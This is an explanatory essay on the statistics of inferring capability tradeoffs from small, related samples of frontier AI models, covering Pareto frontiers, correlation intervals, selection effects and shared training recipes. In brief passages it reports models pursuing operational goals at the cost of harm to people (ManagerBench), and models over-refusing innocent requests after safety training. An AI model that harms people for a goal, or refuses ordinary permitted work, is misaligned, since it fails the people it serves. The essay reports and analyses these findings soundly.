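# Inferring fundamental capability tradeoffs from small populations of frontier models

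## What does it mean to say that two capabilities trade off?

Two capabilities of an AI model trade off when more of one means less of the other. Researchers have reported quite a few such tradeoffs. Models that refuse more harmful requests appear to refuse more innocent ones too. Models that hold to a right answer under pressure appear slower to accept a correction, and training for programming appears to make models somewhat worse at mathematics. Many of these reports rest on comparisons of a few dozen existing models or fewer. Such comparisons can support conclusions of very different strength, and people use the word "tradeoff" for all of them.

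### Models, benchmarks and recipes

Frontier models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers that developers set by training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage is pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or reward it for desirable outputs and penalise it for bad ones. The reward can come from human judgements or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, from checking whether the answer is correct.

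A training recipe is the combination of data, objectives and procedures that a developer uses to make a model. Outsiders seldom know the full recipe. A few developers are very open, but the public and policymakers know little about how companies build most of the leading models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of programming problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. A score measures the capability only indirectly. Many benchmarks are out of date, and some are contaminated, meaning that a model has trained on the test questions. If contamination inflates one score but not another, the two scores can diverge even though the underlying skills do not conflict.

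A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. There is no single agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out, but definitions based on capability all set a threshold that moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose results across a wide range of benchmarks are no more than a year behind the best available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, requires a model to outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. California's Senate Bill 53 instead uses the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contrasts this rule with definitions based on the range of tasks a model can perform.

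Few models count as frontier models under any definition that compares them with the best, and the cost of development reduces the number further. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the Safety Report's estimate, and total research spending is higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, a category that also includes unreleased models. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same analysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories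 of Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power. Most states cannot afford to replicate such models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only producers in practice.

A researcher who wants a bigger sample can add open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), these have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. A typical comparison therefore covers a few finished products from a few companies, plus some trailing open-weight models.

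### Domination and the Pareto frontier

Suppose that a researcher gives five models a coding test and a mathematics test, each marked out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 80 |
| E | 50 | 70 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C, with 80 against 70 in coding and 65 against 60 in mathematics, and D likewise dominates E. No model dominates A, which has the best coding score, or D, which has the best mathematics score. No model dominates B either, because only A matches or beats it at coding, and A is worse at mathematics.

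The undominated options, here A, B and D, make up the Pareto frontier. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a study of accuracy and efficiency in language models, includes a proof that every finite set of models has exactly one such frontier, whatever their scores. The frontier slopes downwards wherever it contains two models with different scores, because a model that scored lower on both capabilities would be dominated. The downward slope from A through B to D therefore follows from the definition and is not evidence that coding and mathematics compete.

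Separately, the correlation across all five models in this table is strongly negative, at about −0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

People use "frontier" to mean two different things, which causes much confusion. The observed frontier contains the undominated models among those that have been built and tested. The achievable frontier contains the undominated combinations of scores among all models that could be built. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, faced this problem when simulating how some 12,000 people leave a university ceremony. They wanted to know whether the simulation fit the real crowd poorly because of badly chosen settings or because of its design. They declared in advance which designs and settings counted as options, and limited every conclusion about the frontier to those options. People who make claims about the frontier for AI models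 also need to declare which models count as options, but often don't.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who looks at the table and announces that coding trades off against mathematics could mean any of four things.

The mildest claim is a correlation, such as that the better coders among these existing models tend to be the worse mathematicians. More careful measurement can refute it, and so can adding models that the study should have included. For example, *ManagerBench* (2025) tested whether leading models would accept harm to people in order to reach an operational goal, and reported "a clear trade-off". GPT-4o and the Qwen models mostly pursued the goal, while GPT-5 and Sonnet-4 avoided harm but lost much of their effectiveness. This finding describes only the models tested. The paper also suggests that current alignment methods over-generalise safety constraints, which may well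 be right, but that is a claim about training methods, and these results alone do not establish it.

A one-recipe claim is that applying a given recipe to a given model, with any settings the recipe allows, never raises both scores. A single run that raises both refutes it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) provides the right kind of evidence because it varied the training directly. All the configurations fell near one descending line, with an R² of 0.77, meaning that a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Even training for safety and helpfulness at the same time only produced another point on that line.

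Next comes the known-recipes claim, that no recipe anyone has used so far can deliver both. One model from any developer refutes it, even if the recipe remains secret, because the developer knows it. The experiment just described contains a warning against sliding from one recipe to all known ones. Some models that supplied its training data scored highly on both safety and helpfulness, and their method was simple: gather information with the available tools, then offer the user clear options without taking direct action. The recipe under test failed to find a strategy that other models were already using. (Those models may have been more capable to begin with, so their scores do not prove that another recipe would have lifted the same starting models.)

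The strongest claim is that the tradeoff is fundamental, meaning that no possible recipe can remove it under stated conditions. One counterexample that meets those conditions is enough to refute this claim too. Supporting it is much harder, because failed attempts don't rule out untried recipes, so it requires an argument that covers every possible recipe, which is in effect a proof.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states exactly what such an argument has to show. Among all the models open to a developer, some are accurate, meaning that their error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, and some meet a further requirement, such as fairness or interpretability. Meeting the requirement forces a loss of accuracy beyond that margin only if no model belongs to both groups. Fazelpour warns against assuming this in advance, because models of nearly equal accuracy can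 differ a great deal in other respects. For the invented table, the question is whether any model at all could score, say, 85 on both tests. None of the five models in the table does, but they are a tiny sample of the possible models.

A fundamental tradeoff implies the known-recipes claim, which implies a one-recipe claim for each recipe in use. None of them implies the correlation claim, because if most models fall well short of a real limit, the better ones can still score higher on both capabilities.

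### The observed frontier as a lower bound

A plot of existing models provides direct evidence only about the correlation claim. A and D may differ in size, data, developer and date as well as in their scores, and nobody made D by taking A and giving up some coding ability. So the plot doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed one model's recipe.

A plot of model scores can refute the stronger claims but gives them little support. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that most commercial models scored above 85 per cent on safety and above 70 per cent on helpfulness, while models specialised for medicine did worse on both than general models of similar size. The paper concludes that safety and capability are "not inherently conflicting objectives". The commercial models' scores do rule out any limit that would prevent a model from reaching both 85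 and 70 on this test, but they leave open whether gaining the last few points of safety reduces helpfulness. Still, this inference is sounder than inferring a conflict because no model scores well on both, since a single model proves that a combination is possible, while the lack of one proves very little.

The observed frontier is a lower bound on what is achievable, because every model on it exists and better ones may be possible. If a sixth model, F, scoring 90 on both tests were added to the table, it would dominate the other five. The observed frontier would shrink to a single point and the tradeoff along it would disappear, though the correlation would stay slightly negative at about −0.11. Real frontiers move too. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) describes new releases pushing out the frontier between price and capability, with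 mid-tier models giving 90 per cent of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost.

Sending every coding question to A and every mathematics question to D gives scores of 90 and 80, which dominates all five original models without training a new model. Whether such a pair counts as an option depends on how the space of options is declared. This approach also requires telling the two kinds of question apart, which is easy for coding and mathematics but harder for harmful and harmless requests.

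*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tried something similar on 3,552 hard cases in which the more helpful of two replies was not the safer one. At every setting, its rule for choosing between a helpfulness-scoring model and a safety "guardian" did better on average than choosing at random. The guardian used the dataset's severity ratings, which a deployed system would not have. In *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025), 12 of 71 models were undominated on size and prediction error. Combinations of these models reached a given error with fewer parameters than single models and lowered the best attainable error, but both results depend on an idealised assumption about how well the models collaborate.

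Economists have long faced this problem with firms. A firm's production frontier, the most it could make from given resources, is unknown. Lovell's *Production Frontier* compares it to the fastest time in which a human could run 100 metres, which is also unknown. We can still rank the runners and see the record fall. Since Michael Farrell's work in 1957, economists have similarly estimated a "best-practice" frontier from the firms they can observe, and they expect technical progress to shift it.

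Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, studied the simplest such estimate. For each level of input, it is the highest output of any observed firm that used no more than that input. Applied to the table, the method gives the best mathematics score among models with at least 75 in coding, which is 65, from B. The true maximum is at least 65 and may be much higher.

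The estimated frontier approaches the true one slowly. With one input, and with firms reasonably common all the way up to the frontier, the typical gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many firms. With three inputs, halving it takes sixteen times as many. These rates assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and models from a few companies are far from meeting that assumption. Even an unlimited number of models would reveal only the frontier of current methods for building them, because untried methods contribute no data.

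The lower bound holds for models' true capabilities, but benchmark scores also include luck. Zhao and colleagues note that testing more options can only move an estimated frontier outwards, but that random error makes the frontier look better than it is, since some options appear undominated because of lucky scores.

### What the confusion costs

A developer who mistakes a pattern for a limit may stop looking for a way round it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this happened with accuracy and interpretability, the ease with which people can follow how a model reaches its predictions. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed the two trading off smoothly, but it was not based on data and its axes had no units. According to Rudin, belief in the tradeoff led many researchers to stop even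 trying to build interpretable models. Her case is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, can require more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define in fields such as computer vision.

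## How much can a handful of models show?

If coding and mathematical ability were unrelated, so that improving one did not affect the other, a chart of ten models would still show a frontier sloping down from the best coder to the best mathematician nine times out of ten. Small samples produce several patterns of this kind, and statisticians worked out the size of most of them long before language models existed. The calculations below assume that the models are independent. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because models that share a training recipe provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

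### Frontiers that appear by chance

If the ten models are ranked from best to worst by coding score, a model can only be dominated by one ranked above it, because those below it are worse at coding. It is therefore undominated exactly when its mathematics score is higher than that of every model above it.

The first model in line is always undominated. If the scores are unrelated, the second has a 1/2 chance of being undominated, since it must have a higher mathematics score than the first. The third must have the highest mathematics score of the first three, which has a chance of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of undominated models is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. This sum grows slowly, from 2.9 for ten models to 4.0 for thirty and 5.2 for a hundred.

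*On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel, 1966) began the study of such counts. The sum also gives the expected number of records in a random sequence (*On expected number of maximal points in polytopes*). If ten equally good runners race one after another, they will set a new best time 2.9 times on average, counting the first run. Likewise, ten equally capable AI models whose scores differ only by luck will produce a frontier of about three models on average.

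The frontier is a single point only if one model leads on both tests. For ten models with unrelated scores, the chance of that is 1 in 10. Otherwise the frontier slopes downwards by definition. Three of the five models in the invented table were on its frontier. If the scores were unrelated, three or more of five models would be on the frontier 38 per cent of the time.

The same argument extends to three scores. If the models are ranked from best to worst on the first score, the model in position k is undominated when no model ahead of it beats it on both of the other scores. The chance of that is the expected number of undominated models among k models on two scores, divided by k. Adding up these chances for ten models gives an expected 5.1 undominated models, or about half. Domination becomes rarer still with more measures. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives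 an upper bound of n(n − 1)/2^n on the chance that at least one of n models is dominated on n independent measures. For ten models on ten measures, that is under 9 per cent. So when a report compares ten models on ten unrelated benchmarks, chance alone would nearly always produce the finding that each "makes its own tradeoffs".

Real scores are usually related. Frontiers are smaller than these figures when scores rise together and larger when they conflict. If the scores of thirty models were perfectly inversely related, all thirty models would be on the frontier, compared with the four expected by chance. The size of a frontier therefore gives some information about whether a tradeoff exists, but finding three or four undominated models out of ten gives almost none.

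### How uncertain is a correlation?

A correlation is better evidence because it uses all the models, not just the undominated ones, but it is still very imprecise when the sample is small.

Even a study of every current frontier model covers only a small sample of the models that current methods might have produced. If the study claims only that these particular models show a pattern, it has no sampling error, because it has left none of them out. But people usually want to know about the next model, or about what developers could have built, and conclusions about those do have sampling error.

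The standard method for measuring this uncertainty comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. He first examined how sample correlations scatter around the true value in *Frequency distribution of the values of the correlation coefficient*. He then took up small samples in particular in *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation* (1921), and set out the method for practical use in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925).

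The difficulty is that a correlation cannot go beyond −1 or 1. If the true value is −0.8, sample values have little room below it and a lot of room above, so they scatter unevenly. The width of the scatter also depends on the true correlation, which is the very thing the researcher does not know. Fisher's solution was to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This stretches out the ends of the range, so that on the new scale 0.99 is further from 0.95 than 0.6 is from zero. Across samples, z roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation.

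If the correlation among ten models is −0.5, the Fisher transformation gives z = −0.549, with a standard error of 1/√7, or 0.378. The 95 per cent interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.290 to 0.191, which converts back to correlations from −0.86 to 0.19. Intervals computed this way contain the true correlation in about 95 per cent of samples.

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of −0.5 |
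|---|---|
| 5 | −0.96 to 0.68 |
| 10 | −0.86 to 0.19 |
| 30 | −0.73 to −0.17 |
| 100 | −0.63 to −0.34 |

With five models, the data are compatible with anything from a nearly perfect negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. Even the correlation of −0.78 in the invented table has a confidence interval from −0.98 to 0.33. For a correlation of −0.5, the interval excludes zero only with about sixteen models or more. With thirty, the sign is reasonably clear but the strength is not. The interval still runs from a relation that accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores to one that accounts for more than half.

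A small sample can hide a real tradeoff as easily as it can produce a false one. If the true correlation is −0.5, a study of ten models has only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, meaning one so strong that unrelated scores would match or exceed it less than 5 per cent of the time. To be significant, the observed correlation must be stronger than 0.63 in either direction, so every study of this size that detects the tradeoff will exaggerate it.

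Comparing two groups of models is even harder. If ten older models show a correlation of −0.5 and ten newer ones show +0.4, the difference is still within the range of chance by Fisher's method, so it doesn't establish that the tradeoff has gone away. Fisher also showed that adjusting for other variables, such as release date, reduces the effective sample by one for each variable, which hardly matters with a hundred models but does with eight.

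Small samples can still be informative, as Fisher stressed. In one of his examples, which used just twenty years of data, from 1885 to 1904, the wheat yield of eastern England had a correlation of −0.629 with autumn rainfall. Under the formula commonly used at the time, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 6 times in a million. The correct figure is about 3,000 in a million, 500 times as often, and the z method comes close with 2,300. The correlation was still clearly significant after the correction, but the old formula had made researchers far too confident.

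The method assumes that the pairs of scores are independent draws from something like a two-dimensional bell curve. Benchmark scores can violate this assumption badly, because the models are related and the scores are bounded between 0 and 100. The intervals in the table are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty that researchers should report.

### Counting the comparisons

Everything so far concerns one pair of benchmarks, chosen in advance. Researchers often search a table of many benchmarks for interesting pairs. Twenty benchmarks make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. If all twenty were unrelated, about 9 or 10 pairs would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. About half of these would be negative correlations, giving four or five spurious tradeoffs and as many spurious synergies.

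With ten models and twenty unrelated benchmarks, the strongest negative correlation among the 190 pairs is typically about −0.78. Shown alone, with a plausible explanation of why those two skills compete for space in a network, it would convince many readers that the tradeoff is real. The frontier charts would be even more misleading. About 171 of the 190 would slope downwards, since the same model would rank first on both tests in only one chart in ten.

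The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs, the threshold for each is about 0.026 per cent. To pass, a correlation must be stronger than 0.91 in either direction with ten models, or 0.62 with thirty. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, but it also misses most real effects of moderate size.

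Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires counting the ones that weren't published. A researcher may have tried several versions of a benchmark, dropped a model that didn't fit or switched from one measure of safety to another, and each of these choices adds a comparison. Where time allows, it is better to pick the pair of measures using one set of models and then test for the tradeoff on models released later. This tests a single prediction made in advance, so it needs no correction.

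The assumption that all twenty benchmarks are unrelated is unrealistic because benchmark scores mostly rise together across AI models. This makes spurious negative correlations rarer than these figures suggest. A negative correlation among mostly positive ones therefore deserves more attention than one among unrelated benchmarks, but it still needs testing on new models.

### Selecting the best creates a tradeoff

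Adding models reduces sampling error but not selection bias, so an estimate from a thousand badly chosen models will be precise but wrong.

Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, according to *Jumping to Conclusions*, but a short volleyball player needs to jump well to compete at a high level, while a tall one can get by without. Selection therefore makes the two traits negatively correlated among elite players. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Berkson (1946), *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, which described the effect in hospital patients. A patient who does not have diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, possibly an inflamed gallbladder, so the two conditions can appear negatively correlated among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

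The general idea is older. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, argued in a paper published in 1903 that selection can produce correlations between the organs of an animal, and that a correlation is therefore not always a sign of cause and effect. (His referee was unenthusiastic. Glaisher (1902), in *Referee's report by James Whitbread Lee Glaisher*, complained that the questions did not need so much mathematics.)

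The mathematics is short for two abilities and a cut on their total. Let X and Y be a model's coding and mathematical ability, independent and normally distributed, each with a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The sum S = X + Y and the difference D = X − Y each have a variance of 2, and for normal distributions S and D are independent of each other.

Suppose a study includes only the top 10 per cent of models by S. For a normal distribution, the top tenth has only 0.169 of the original variance, so the variance of S falls from 2 to 0.338. The difference D is independent of S, so its variance stays at 2. The selected models have nearly the same total but differ as much as before in how they divide it between coding and mathematics, so the two abilities appear to trade off.

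Because X is half of S + D and Y is half of S − D, the correlation between them works out as

(variance of S − variance of D)/(variance of S + variance of D)

Before selection, this is zero. Afterwards it is (0.338 − 2)/(0.338 + 2), or −0.71.

If the two abilities have a true correlation of +0.7, the sum starts with a variance of 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 and the difference with 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Selection reduces the first to 0.169 × 3.4 = 0.575 and leaves the second alone. The correlation becomes (0.575 − 0.6)/(0.575 + 0.6), or −0.02. A strong positive relation has vanished. Other cuts follow from the same formula:

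| Models studied | Correlation if the true value is 0 | Correlation if the true value is +0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.70 |
| Top 50% by total | −0.47 | 0.35 |
| Top 10% by total | −0.71 | −0.02 |
| Top 1% by total | −0.82 | −0.29 |

The table implies that when models are heavily selected, finding no correlation between two abilities is a sign that they were positively correlated before selection. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, make this argument about university admissions. Critics of standardised tests point out that scores often show no positive correlation with success among admitted students. But universities admit some students with low scores because the rest of their application is exceptional, and others with weak applications because their scores are high. If the test were useless, Huber and colleagues argue, the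 correlation among admitted students should be negative.

### How far AI releases resemble this filter

A developer trains or considers more candidates than it releases, and it is least likely to release those that are mediocre at everything. A model with an obvious weakness may still be worth releasing if it is outstanding at something else, such as coding. Researchers often narrow the sample further by studying only frontier models. When they define the frontier by results across a range of benchmarks, they are selecting models by something close to their total score.

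The effect is probably weaker than −0.71 in most cases, however, because that figure assumes selection on the total of only two abilities. If developers or researchers select the top 10 per cent of models on the sum of ten independent abilities, the correlation between any two abilities among the selected models is only −0.09, since a model weak in one can make up for it in any of the other nine. Selection is therefore a serious explanation for an apparent tradeoff mainly when the two abilities dominated the decision.

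The form of the selection rule also matters. If a developer sets a separate minimum for each ability, such as one pass mark in coding and another in safety, abilities that were independent before selection remain independent afterwards, because strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. Taking the top 10 per cent by coding alone would reduce a true correlation of +0.7 between coding and mathematics to about +0.37 without reversing it, and the slope of the line that predicts mathematics from coding would not change. Fisher drew the same distinction for an experimenter who breeds only from fathers of chosen heights. The experiment can still show how much taller the daughters of taller fathers are, but the correlation "may be wholly vitiated by selection". A threshold on training computation, such as California's, does not depend on scores, so a model cannot meet it by making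 up for weakness in one ability with strength in another.

Developers also send weak candidates back for more training, which admissions officers cannot do. Outsiders do not know how many candidates a company discards, or why, so nobody can tell from public data which row of the table applies. Researchers can add weaker and older models to the sample and check whether the negative correlation persists. If it fades as the range widens, selection is a likely cause, but a wider range also brings in differences in general ability, which can push correlations upwards whether or not selection caused the negative one.

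However large its effect, this filter removes only bad models, so any candidate that was excellent at both skills would have passed. If the abilities are independent, such candidates are rare, with only one in a hundred in the top tenth on both. A gap in the upper right corner of a chart of released models may therefore mean only that developers have not tried enough candidates.

### Noisy scores and easy tests

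Benchmark scores also introduce distortions, the most common of which is noise. If a model has an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test will typically be off by about 4 points. An error of that size matters little when models' scores range from 20 to 90, but the real differences between frontier models may be no larger than the error.

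Independent errors pull a correlation towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. With errors of 4 points and real differences of about 5, each reliability is 25/(25 + 16), or 0.61. A true correlation of −0.8 would then appear as −0.49, and one of +0.8 as +0.49, so this noise hides synergies as well as tradeoffs.

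Errors that affect both scores can create the appearance of a tradeoff where none exists. If the same judge rates each answer for brevity and completeness, mistaking an answer for longer than it is can lower its brevity rating and raise its completeness rating. Selection can also make luck on one test negatively correlated with luck on the other. Suppose a researcher picks the top models from a leaderboard by total score and then correlates the same test scores. A model that was unlucky on one test must have been strong or lucky on the other to be picked. Rerunning both tests on the selected models removes the part of the correlation that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from selecting on real ability.

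Ceilings are a different problem, because a test that most models nearly ace cannot separate the good from the very good. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes this among applicants to medical school in Hamburg, where under a third won a place in 2011. Candidates who expected to do badly did not apply, and the rest prepared hard. As a result, scores moved closer to the test's maximum and varied less, which weakened their correlation with later success in the course and made it difficult to show that the test worked.

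A test's ceiling can change which models are on the frontier. If the coding test in the invented table could not measure ability above 70, A, B and C would all score 70, and the correlation would weaken from −0.78 to about −0.63. A, the best coder of the five, would drop off the frontier because B would match it in coding and beat it in mathematics. If the mathematics test also had a ceiling, at 65, B would have full marks on both tests and would be the only model on the frontier. The apparent tradeoff would disappear even though the models had not changed, and it would return if both tests were made harder.

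## How do shared training recipes create or hide a tradeoff?

Fisher's intervals treat each model as independent evidence, but models in the same family share much of a training recipe. A family is a group of models from one developer or with one ancestor. If a developer's choices set two traits at once, all of its models will show the same combination, so a chart of thirty models may reflect only six or seven decisions.

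### One decision, many points

Suppose developer P wants its models to stop giving in when users insist on something false. It writes training dialogues in which the user is always wrong and the model keeps its answer. P's models learn to keep correct answers under pressure, but also to ignore valid corrections, because the users in their training data were never right. Developer Q, whose customers complain of stubborn models, writes only dialogues in which the user is right. Its models learn to accept corrections, but also to give in to pressure. Each developer then releases four models trained on its dialogues.

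The eight models form two clusters at opposite ends of a downward slope, and the negative correlation looks significant by Fisher's method. But the choice of training dialogues is a confounder, a common cause of both scores. It can explain the pattern even if the skills don't conflict, since a developer that wrote both kinds of dialogue might produce models with both skills. The chart can't show whether that would happen, because neither developer wrote both kinds.

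Further releases make the error more convincing because each new version of P's model is trained on the same dialogues, scores close to earlier versions and seems to confirm the finding. Other tendencies, such as readily refusing requests, can persist across versions in the same way.

Companies also share parts of their training recipes. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) point out in *PhyloLM* that developers build few new models from scratch. Many models start from another developer's trained network. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, for instance, both descend from Mistral 7B. Others share raw data. The developers of OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models each used some version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, which can pass on habits as well as skills. Developers can also reuse public preference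 data (collections of judgements about which of two answers is better) or copy a published training method. If P's dialogues became a popular public dataset, a researcher could find the same tradeoff in models from ten companies, all because of one decision.

### What a family is worth as evidence

Suppose that n models fall into families of m, and that the scores of any two members of a family correlate at r. The average of all n scores is then only as precise as an average over this many unrelated models:

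n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up variances. If each score has a variance of 1, the total for m unrelated models has a variance of m. Relatedness adds r for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the variance to m(1 + (m − 1)r). Relatedness therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r and divides the effective sample size by the same factor.

With 32 models in 8 families of four and r = 0.8, the effective number of unrelated models is 32/3.4, or about 9. Adding more models to each family hardly helps, because at this value of r eight families can never count as more than 8/0.8 = 10 unrelated models. Uneven family sizes reduce the effective number further. If one developer supplies 11 of the 32 models and the other seven supply three each, it falls below 7.

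Similarity within families reduces the effective sample size slightly less for a correlation between two traits than for an average, because it matters only when siblings resemble each other on both traits. If the traits are unrelated, the r in the formula becomes the product of the two within-family correlations. With 0.8 for each, the product is 0.64, and the 32 models provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. A researcher who counts them as 32 will call any correlation stronger than 0.35 significant, and will find a significant correlation between unrelated traits nearly 30 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. An observed correlation of −0.5 would look clearly negative to that researcher, but 11 independent models are too few to rule out zero.

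A study can estimate r from its own scores, as the share of the variation that lies between families. The estimate is rough. With eight families of four and an estimate of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval for r runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. But the effective number of models for an average stays between 8 and 12 across that range, so even a rough estimate is enough to rule out an effective number of 32.

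### Opposite trends within and between families

Relatedness between models can exaggerate the evidence, and it can also give a trend the wrong sign for the researcher's question. In this invented example, three developers each release a small, a medium and a large model. Each cell gives the coding score, then the mathematics score.

| Developer | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80, 50 | 85, 55 | 90, 60 |
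| Q | 65, 65 | 70, 70 | 75, 75 |
| R | 50, 80 | 55, 85 | 60, 90 |

Within every family, the larger models are better at both skills, and the correlation between the two scores is +1. Across all nine models, it is −0.8. Differences between developers' families account for 1,350 of the total squared variation of 1,500 in each score, and differences within families account for the other 150. The two scores move in opposite directions between families and together within them, so the overall correlation is (−1,350 + 150)/1,500. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

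Both trends are real, but they apply to different questions. A customer choosing one of the nine models has to choose between stronger coding and stronger mathematics. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model will lose mathematical ability should look at the trend within families, which shows no such loss. Neither trend shows whether a new recipe could combine P's coding with R's mathematics.

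The reversal can also hide a tradeoff. Suppose the three developers averaged 55, 70 and 85 on both tests, but within each family, each 5-point gain in coding came with a 5-point loss in mathematics. All three developers would face a tradeoff, yet coding and mathematics scores would have a correlation of +0.8 across the nine models.

### How alike are language models?

Yax and colleagues borrowed a method from population genetics to measure how closely models are related from their outputs alone. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 short texts, sampled 32 continuations of each and compared the first four characters. Two models are close if they tend to continue the same texts in the same way, much as two human populations are close if they carry the same gene variants at similar rates. The study, which is now mainly of historical interest, covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones.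 The family trees mostly grouped models with their known relatives. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree built from mathematical texts exactly matched the true one, while the tree built from programming texts had the right branches but put the root in the wrong place.

The closeness of outputs also carried over to benchmark scores. To test this, Yax and colleagues trained a predictor on all families but one and then used it to estimate the scores of the family they had left out. Across six benchmarks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. So a model's resemblance to models outside its own family says a good deal about how it will score, which is a warning against treating families as unrelated to each other. (Some of this may simply reflect ability, since strong models may continue texts alike because they are strong.)

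Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similarities in how two models answer open-ended prompts predict that they will choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. They collected repeated answers to 100 prompts from 38 models from 20 providers. For each pair of models, they measured how much better the answers compressed together than apart, a sign of shared structure, and subtracted what answer length and character frequency would explain.

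Tieman and Markou found that, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs of models that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.12, and it shrank to about −0.11 with their strongest measure of meaning. They also found little diversity across the 20 providers. Their intuition is that this is because training data, architectures and pipelines have converged, possibly with help from distillation.

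The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models rather than pairs to compute uncertainty on each benchmark. This is an improvement, but it still treats two models from the same provider as independent draws.

The best source of figures for each type of related model is Yang and Chen (2026), *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They studied how much of a lead on a public leaderboard could come from privately testing many variants and publishing the best one, as Meta did with 27 variants of Llama 4. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, which they measured by how strongly two models' right and wrong answers correlate across a benchmark's questions. They combined their own measurements with earlier datasets.

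| Relation between the two models | Correlation of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Different base models | about 0.48 |
| A base model and its instruction-trained version | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Community merges and light retrainings of one base | about 0.71 |
| Successive versions from one organisation | about 0.78 |
| A controlled series trained from one base | about 0.90 |

Even models with different bases correlate at nearly 0.5, partly because some questions are hard for all models. The correlation between a base model and its instruction-trained version can be barely higher, which suggests that post-training changes a lot.

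These numbers describe whether two models miss the same questions, so they can't be put directly into the formula for effective sample size. The r in that formula describes whether siblings have similar overall scores compared with models from other families. Yang and Chen also show how much such figures depend on the choice of score. In the controlled series, answers pooled over two benchmarks correlated at 0.90, but the sampling errors in the average of the two benchmark scores correlated at only 0.46. The siblings were much less alike on the smaller benchmark, which contributed 91 per cent of the random error in the average because it had only 1,319 questions, against 14,042 in the larger one. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation of 0.46 rose to 0.92.

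The effective number of models also depends on the question. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants correlated at 0.86 are equivalent to about 5 independent ones for judging how far luck can lift the best variant above a rival. If the variants are averaged instead, the formula makes all 27 equivalent to barely more than one. A study that reports an effective sample size therefore needs to state which question it applies to.

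### Samples too alike to show a tradeoff

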